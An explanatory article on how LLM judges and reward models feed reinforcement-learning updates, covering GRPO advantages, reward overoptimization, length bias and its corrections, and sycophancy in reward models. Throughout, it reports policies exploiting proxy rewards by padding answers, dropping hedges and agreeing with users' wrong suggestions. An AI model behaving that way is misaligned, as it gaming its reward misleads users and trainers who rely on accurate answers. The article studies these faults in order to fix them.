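# Length bias, sycophancy and non-determinism in LLM judges used as rewards, and the shift to symbolic feedback

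## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Developers first train a large language model (LLM) to predict existing text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scoring system is often a second LLM, called an LLM judge, which reads the answer and writes a verdict or a score.

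LLM judges have three documented faults. They respond to the length of an answer, they favour answers that agree with the user, and they sometimes give different verdicts on the same answer. Partly because learned scorers proved easy to exploit, developers of models for mathematics and programming have turned to programs that check an answer by fixed rules, for instance by comparing its final number with a known solution. How much damage a fault does depends on the calculation that turns a verdict into a training update, which cancels some large errors completely but leaves some tiny ones in.

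### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe the situation as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

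GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is one of the easier versions of the loop to follow. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Let a frozen copy of the current policy write a group of answers to each prompt. The sampling is random, so the answers differ.
3. Give every answer a reward.
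4. Compare each reward with the others in its group. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. Adjust the policy's parameters so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the company's later reasoning model, reports 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage because the reward is a single number for the whole text. If a correct solution opens with two paragraphs of flattery, the training step makes both the solution and the flattery more probable.

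GRPO discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. GRPO also applies a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of an earlier reference copy. According to *DeepSeekMath*, a KL penalty is the standard way to keep a policy from exploiting the reward too much.

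### Where the reward comes from

The number in step 3 can come from a reward model, an LLM judge or a symbolic checker.

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, with no explanation. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer, and it learns from pairs: for each prompt an annotator has seen two answers, A and B, and picked one. Training then fits scores r(A) and r(B) to those choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

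P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that the annotator picks A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotators' actual choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scale has no natural zero. The data record which answer the annotator picked, but not why. If annotators picked the longer answer more often, for whatever reason, a score that rises with length predicts their choices better, and training will tend to produce such a score.

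*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists an LLM judge's inputs as the item to assess, the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer. The item may be one answer, a pair or a whole list. The judge outputs text containing a score, a ranking or a label, perhaps with an explanation and suggestions for improvement, and the training program has to extract a number from it. The form of the question can matter. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 but still not prefer the first when it sees the two side by side.

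A symbolic checker tests an answer against something stored in advance, such as the known solution or a set of test cases, and returns a pass or a fail. The reward is usually 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

The three came into wide use in roughly that order, though AI-written labels at first trained reward models rather than replacing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human choices supplies the reward, became known through OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. AI feedback then replaced costly human verdicts with a model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from checking the outcome, as the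 newest stage. It traces RLVR from the open model Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1 and treats it as an addition to RLHF rather than a successor.

Real pipelines combine different kinds of reward. DeepSeek trained R1 with fixed rules on mathematics, code and logic, and with reward models on general requests. An LLM judge labeled the preference pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. A reward model can learn a judge's biases from such labels and pass them on to the policy, even if the judge never scores the policy's outputs.

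### From reward to advantage

GRPO turns rewards into advantages with one line of arithmetic:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight answers to a mathematics problem is right and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125. The squared deviations add up to 0.875. Dividing by seven, as the sample standard deviation requires, gives 0.125, whose square root is about 0.354. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by this standard deviation. The right answer therefore gets 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each wrong answer gets −0.125 / 0.354, or about −0.35. Some implementations divide by eight instead, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which would give 2.65 and −0.38. The choice rescales all the advantages by about 7% without changing their order or proportions.

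If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing (a small constant in the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, prevents a division by zero). Other changes to the rewards have less obvious effects:

| Rewards in a group of eight | Advantage of the higher-scoring answers | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| one 1, seven 0 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| one 1.3, seven 0.3 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
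| two 1, six 0 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| one 0.71, seven 0.70 | 2.47 | −0.35 |

In the row with 1.3 and 0.3, the judge scores every answer 0.3 too high. This raises the mean by 0.3 as well, so the error cancels when the mean is subtracted. A judge can therefore be badly wrong about how good answers are in general and still train a policy well.

A judge's error does not cancel if it differs between answers in a group. In the row with two rewards of 1, the judge has accepted one wrong answer. That answer's advantage rises from −0.35 to 1.62, so the update now makes it more probable, and the right answer's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.62.

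The last row causes the most trouble for judges. Suppose all eight answers are equally good, but the judge scores one of them 0.01 higher because of its tone. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so that 0.01 produces the same update as the difference between right and wrong in the top row. The constant in the denominator reduces this effect only when the differences are about as small as the constant itself. A checker that gives 1 or 0 would have given all eight answers the same reward and left the policy unchanged. As a policy improves and its answers become similar in quality, a growing share of the updates comes from the judge's remaining preferences.

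### Why optimization magnifies small errors

A scorer that agrees with people on nearly every ordinary pair of answers may still be a poor training target. Optimization pushes a model toward the highest-scoring answers rather than ordinary ones, and these include answers the scorer overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

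They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N, which samples N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N is convenient for such experiments because it needs no training and its KL divergence from the starting policy can be calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 6 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

With both methods the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-N followed

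gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

where α sets the early gains and β the losses that overtake them. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the policy is back where it started. They had settled on this form from runs with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted a run with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores. The KL penalty, one of the two brakes in GRPO, only worked like stopping earlier: it did not give more gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

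These were GPT-3-era models, but the pattern has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and N up to 8,192, and asked how far one can safely optimize given M preference comparisons. In their theoretical model the true gain can never exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

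where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple enough. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimization has no true quality left to find and can only exploit the proxy. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: on a pure square-root-of-logarithm curve, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Their measured peaks fit that shape very well and rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost equally well. They tested best-of-N and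 a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

DeepSeek saw the same divergence in a real training run. When it used the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. For R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### Systematic and random error

A judge's scoring errors can be systematic or random. A systematic error shifts scores the same way every time, as when a judge adds a little for each extra paragraph. A random error changes from run to run, so the same answer can pass once and fail the next time. Length bias and sycophancy are systematic errors, while non-determinism produces random ones.

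Neither systematic nor random errors cancel within a group, because both affect some answers more than others. (A systematic error differs from the constant error in the table, which raises every answer's score by the same amount.) Over thousands of groups, the bias towards extra paragraphs accumulates because it pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. Random errors favour different answers in different groups and mostly average out, so they mainly make learning slower and noisier.

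Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise, so if the two variances are equal, the true gain is half the apparent gain. Noise of this kind never turns a gain into a loss, so it cannot explain a gold reward that falls. They attribute most of the fall to patterns that held in the reward model's training data but fail outside it. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the benefit has stopped.

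The newer experiments fit this. When Aouad and colleagues replaced the gold model's clean labels with random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of the labels changed. True quality still grew with data along much the same kind of curve, though the fit was somewhat looser. But draws from that formula mostly reverse pairs that were nearly tied, where a wrong label does the least harm. The noise was also in the labels used to train the proxy, not in the verdicts given during reinforcement learning.

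A judge can also be both random and biased. Suppose it accepts a confident wrong answer on three readings out of ten and a hesitant wrong answer on one out of ten. Individual verdicts are unpredictable, but on average they favour confidence, and the model learns that average preference over a long training run.

The two kinds of error need different remedies, and DeepSeek used both when it built the preference pairs for R1's helpfulness reward model. It ran the judge four times on each pair, shuffled which answer came first, averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a clear margin. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias toward long answers. DeepSeek handled length separately, by making sure that the preferred and rejected answers were of comparable length across the whole dataset.

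## Length bias: when more words change the score

A longer answer is often better because it may include a step that a shorter one skips or a warning that the reader needs. Length bias is the part of the reward that comes from length alone, with correctness and content held fixed. It matters in training because a policy can easily lengthen its answer even when it cannot solve the problem.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 to an answer's score for every 300 extra tokens. If two answers are equally good but one is 300 tokens longer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the longer one a 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%, chance of winning. With 900 extra tokens, the bonus is 1.8 and the chance rises to 86%. Even if the longer answer's content scores 0.5 lower, 300 extra tokens are enough to put it 0.1 ahead.

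Length bias affects training more than a 65–35 split suggests, because GRPO and best-of-N use the scores themselves, and the longer answer gets the higher score every time.

### How length gets into a reward model

A slight preference for longer answers in the training data is enough to bias a reward model toward length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three public datasets, then used those reward models to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open questions, Stack's labels come from upvotes on Stack Exchange forums, and RLCD consists of dialogues with machine-generated preferences. They trained the Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the forerunner of GRPO. PPO estimates advantages with a second model instead of GRPO's group average.

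| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Mean tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

Raters preferred the longer answer in only slightly more than half of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely among answers to the same prompt. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap of every training pair across passes over the data. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward model had learned little from them. Where the model became confident, raters had usually preferred the longer answer. Most of its confident mistakes were pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer.

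For the last column, they sorted answers from before and after training by length, into bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from answers moving into longer bins.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Simulated annotators, which were themselves LLMs, preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

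Annotators' preference for long answers explains only part of the formula's success. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than the formula did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty also contributes. The original model would be unlikely to write repetitive padding, so a policy under that penalty has to lengthen its answers with plausible description. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

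Length bias also affected leaderboards. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare each answer with a baseline model's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues prompted the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to be detailed.

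Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The logistic function is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term measures how good the model is in general, the instruction term how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and φ how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length. The tanh flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. After fitting, they set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate the result if both models' answers were equally long. They also limit φ during fitting. Otherwise a developer could cut short the answers on which a model does badly, and the regression would attribute the bad results to shortness and correct for them.

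With this correction, the baseline's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models in common, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method corrects a ranking after the judge has voted, so a policy trained on the judge's raw scores would still be exposed to the bias.

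### Some newer scorers penalize length

Developers of reward models have since curated their training data to counter a preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation but the same final answer, bringing the average to 477 words.

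They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. If length had no effect, the two rates would match.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
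| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model shows the classic bias toward longer solutions. It could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, and its 84% in the second column came from length. The four newer models tend to favor shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B does worst among them, scoring the wrong solution higher on 44% of the problems once the correct one was padded.

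A penalty on padding is defensible, since most readers dislike padding too. Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to take length into account, but all five models fail their test because verbosity alone can make them prefer a wrong answer. The rewriting may have introduced flaws other than length, so the direction of the drop is more certain than its size.

A raw correlation between length and score can be misleading. On RewardBench 2, a broad test set for reward models, the same four models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers in ordinary data tend to contain more information, so a reward model can penalize padding and still give long answers higher scores on average.

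LLM judges also differ in how they respond to length. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) compared five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer text, a Llama judge and two Gemini judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o a nearly neutral −0.04. All five did recognize missing content: when one answer was complete and the other cut off, they picked the complete one in at least 88% of cases. None of these is a current model, and their scores vary too much to safely predict a new judge's bias from an old one's, so developers have to measure it. A fixed correction against long answers could worsen the bias of a judge that already prefers short ones.

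### Length penalties

The simplest repair subtracts something from the reward for every token. Singhal and colleagues used

new reward = reward + (1 − length / N) × σ

where N is a length the policy should not exceed and σ the recent spread of rewards. An answer half as long as N gains σ/2, an answer of length N gains nothing, and a longer one loses. On WebGPT and Stack the training then failed: the reward no longer rose. On RLCD it worked in the narrow sense that answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the simulated annotators preferred them to the unpenalized policy's answers in only 44% of comparisons.

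A penalty can also succeed at shortening answers and do damage elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. As λ rose:

- mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens;
- accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change;
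- accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%;
- the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and it became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

With λ at 0, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence were the same after training as before, so the penalty caused the damage rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The likely mechanism involves hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". A length penalty discourages them because they add tokens, and reward models also tend to score them lower. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average. Dropping a hedge can therefore raise the reward in two ways. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias pushes the policy toward a related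 one. Their reward model already marked verbose answers down on GSM8K, so the length penalty pushed further in the same direction, perhaps unnecessarily.

### Contrastive training pairs

Another approach is to change the data so that length no longer predicts the winner, as DeepSeek did with R1's preference pairs. Singhal and colleagues tried this by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every length difference.

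The results varied by dataset. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, and the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model. The annotators preferred these answers to the standard policy's in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing removes the overall advantage of long answers, but it does not add examples in which content varies independently of length.

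Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, wrote such examples on purpose. Take a pair in which the reward model scores A above B, and A is longer. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length with the same meaning, giving A′, and does the same for B at A's length. It makes several such variants.
2. The reward model scores the variants. If its preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they count the original pair as length-biased.
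3. For a biased pair, they add (A′, B) to the training data with B as the winner. The two are equally long, so length cannot explain the choice.
4. GPT-4o-mini also writes A″, which is as long as A but has worse content, for example because a detail is missing. They add (A, A″) with A as the winner.

They applied this to about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and 47% counted as biased. Because these pairs were selected for a length gap, the rate across a whole dataset would be different. The procedure yielded about 412,000 new training pairs.

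Kim and colleagues then trained policies with 3 billion parameters, using PPO, and compared them with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. Using the retrained reward model instead of the original raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 18.97% to 37.18% and shortened the average answer by 45%. Even the uncorrected win rate, which is normally higher for longer answers, rose from 28.45% to 32.55%. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement, because an earlier debiasing method, ODIN, produced even shorter answers in the same setup and won only 12.19%.

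The reward model itself looks less impressive. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so it went from usually scoring the longer answer higher to doing no better than chance. Step 3 also has a weakness, because the label saying that B beats A′ comes from a reward model and not from a person. If that reward model misjudges content at equal length, a model trained on the new data will learn the mistake.

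### Removing a length direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues tried to correct a reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into lists of numbers called hidden states, and its output layer converts the last hidden state, h, into the reward. If the model encodes verbosity roughly as a direction in the space of hidden states, one can find that direction and delete it.

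To find it, they took the hidden states for verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems, averaged each set and subtracted:

p = normalize(mean h of verbose answers − mean h of concise answers)

Normalizing gives p a length of 1. Correctness is the same on both sides, so the difference mostly reflects verbosity. When scoring a new answer, they remove the component of h that lies along p:

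h_null = h − α (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends in the verbose direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. The length correction uses α = 1, which removes all of it. In two dimensions, for example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (4, 2), then p · h = 4 and h_null = (1.6, −1.2). The dot product of h_null and p is zero, and the output layer computes the reward from h_null as usual.

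On the GSM8K test, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with verbose correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Accuracy with concise answers hardly changed for the four newer models. The DeBERTa model's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as one would expect after the method removed its only cue. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method therefore corrected both directions of bias with the same operation, whereas a length penalty would have to change sign. It did not work for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

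Best-of-N is a better test of its use in training because the reward model has to choose among many answers to one prompt. Fein and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 answers to each of 807 new GSM8K questions and let each reward model pick one. The average absolute correlation between reward and length within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

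Nearly all of that gain comes from the DeBERTa model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points. Their correlations with length were already close to zero on these questions, so there was little to correct. The large drops in the earlier test involved correct answers almost three times as long as the concise ones. Ordinary samples from a single model probably differ much less in length, though a policy could still drift into that range during training.

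They also ran best-of-64 on 512 AlpacaEval prompts, with a direction recalculated from 293 others. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the models, the new picks had a length-controlled win rate of 51% to 54% against the uncorrected reward models' picks. For AllenAI-Llama-8B the win rate was 46%, so the correction made its choices worse.

### Corrections that hold only on average

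A correction can remove the link between reward and length across a whole dataset but leave one among the answers to each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues showed this with a method Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers and subtracts the curve from the scores. Over the pooled AlpacaEval candidates, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

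Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, though, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 before the correction to 0.12 after it. The correlation was now negative for all four newer reward models, so selection favoured short answers. On GSM8K, by contrast, all four newer models now favoured long answers more strongly than before. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

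For example, suppose a factual question has two answers, of 100 and 200 tokens, and each earns a reward of 1. An essay request has two answers, of 900 and 1,000 tokens, and each earns 5. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four answers, reward rises by about 0.5 per 100 tokens because the essays are longer and happen to score higher. Subtracting that trend removes the overall correlation, but it also takes about 0.5 more from the longer answer in each pair than from the shorter one, which creates a bias toward brevity.

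GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so the gap between essays and factual questions would have cancelled anyway, but the new gap between two answers to the same question remains. Anyone checking a length correction for use in training should therefore measure the correlation between length and score within prompts, on answers that the policy produces.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works, one that shifts the bias elsewhere and one that lowers true quality can all get the same scores on a fixed test set, because the outcome also depends on the policy that the reward will train. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough information to tell these cases apart. The review includes the projection method, which some of the same researchers developed. In their re-evaluation, it lowered quality for one of five reward models.

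### Length growth without a judge

When a symbolic checker compares a final answer with the known solution, the length of the text doesn't affect the score. This removes the scorer's contribution to length bias, but answers still grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of this growth, which many took as a sign of developing reasoning skills, may come from the way GRPO averages its loss.

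GRPO averages over each answer's tokens before averaging over the group. In effect it divides the advantage that all the tokens share by the answer's length. Take the group from the previous section, with one right answer out of eight and advantages of 2.47 and −0.35:

| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token without the two divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 200 | 0.0124 | 0.875 |
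| right | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.875 |
| wrong | 200 | −0.0018 | −0.125 |
| wrong | 1,000 | −0.0004 | −0.125 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. In GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a fifth of the penalty that a token of the short wrong answer gets. The policy therefore moves away from short mistakes faster than from long ones, and its mistakes get longer. Short right answers gain more per token than long ones, so right answers get shorter.

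The last column shows Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a fix by Liu and colleagues. It drops the division by length and also the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are almost always or almost never solved. An answer's advantage is then its reward minus the group mean, here 0.875 or −0.125, and it applies in full to every token. In their experiments, this stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

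Whether outputs get longer or shorter should depend on how often the policy succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on models that also process images, points out that a hard training set yields more wrong answers, so the pressure toward longer outputs lasts until the policy solves most of its questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some direct evidence for the role of wrong answers. It compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method, and the one that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers.

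It is still unclear how much of the growth this explains. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as fairly small, because right and wrong answers generally contribute about equally to a step, in opposite directions. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and similar changes as only a partial fix. Longer reasoning may also help on hard problems, in which case some of the growth is useful.

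Adding a small brevity bonus to the checker's verdict to keep answers from growing can reinforce wrong answers. *EFRame* (2025) explains that when every answer in a group is wrong, the checker gives each of them 0, so only the bonus distinguishes them. Even a tiny bonus then produces a full-sized update, like the judge's extra 0.01 for tone in the previous section, and the update favours a wrong answer because it was short. *EFRame* therefore keeps to plain pass-or-fail rewards wherever it can.

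## Sycophancy: when agreement with the user earns reward

Unlike length, sycophancy can't be identified from the answer alone, because it depends on what the user wrote. An answer is sycophantic if the model would have named Canberra as the capital of Australia but switched to Sydney because the user suggested it. Answering Sydney to a neutral question is an ordinary mistake.

Researchers use "sycophancy" for two separate faults in models that score answers. The first is a preference for answers that agree with the user. A reward model or LLM judge reads the user's message along with the answer and may score agreement above accuracy, so a policy trained on its scores learns to agree with people. The second is an LLM judge's tendency to reverse its verdict when someone disputes it. This can affect training only if a person or the policy itself can argue with the judge.

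### Reward models that favor the user's answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four free-form writing tasks, then looked for a cause in human preference data. In that data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

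Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for sycophancy, the same five they had tested for length bias. Favoring the user's answer is more defensible when a model can't identify the correct one, so for each model they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest without a hint. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and scored the options again.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
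|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

A scorer that ignored the suggestions would show 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. DeBERTa picks the suggested answer about 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so once the user has offered an opinion, its scores carry almost no information about correctness. AllenAI-Llama-8B picks nearly every right suggestion but also more than half of the wrong ones. Even Skywork-Qwen-8B, the best of the five, switches away from a correct answer on almost a quarter of the questions.

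Deference to the user probably doesn't explain all of this. When the user suggests the correct answer, Skywork-Llama-8B rejects it on 10.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion. Adding any sentence to the prompt seems to change some of its rankings.

When applied to sycophancy, the projection method that worked for length also removed useful agreement, probably because it requires the unwanted feature to have its own direction. Verbosity is fairly easy to separate from correctness, since a correct solution can be concise or verbose. Agreement is harder to separate because when the user is right, a correct answer agrees with them.

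Suppose a reward model represents agreement and correctness as unit vectors with a dot product of 0.8. Removing the agreement direction shortens the correctness vector to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The model then gives high scores less often to answers that agree with mistaken users, but it also has less information for identifying correct answers.

### Agreement in human preference data

This overlap may come from the data used to train reward models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices at Meta. Their LLM grader classifies the user's claim as valid or invalid and rates how far an answer agrees with it, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In one of their checks, the grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

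For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The results, in percentage points, vary with the kind of claim:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
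| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People only mildly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and often did so when the user was right. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a moral claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

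Even a mild preference can do harm. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Singhal and colleagues' reward models learned a strong length bias from datasets in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also acknowledge that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement may be rewarded for good reasons, and a reward model may still learn from it to reward agreement in general.

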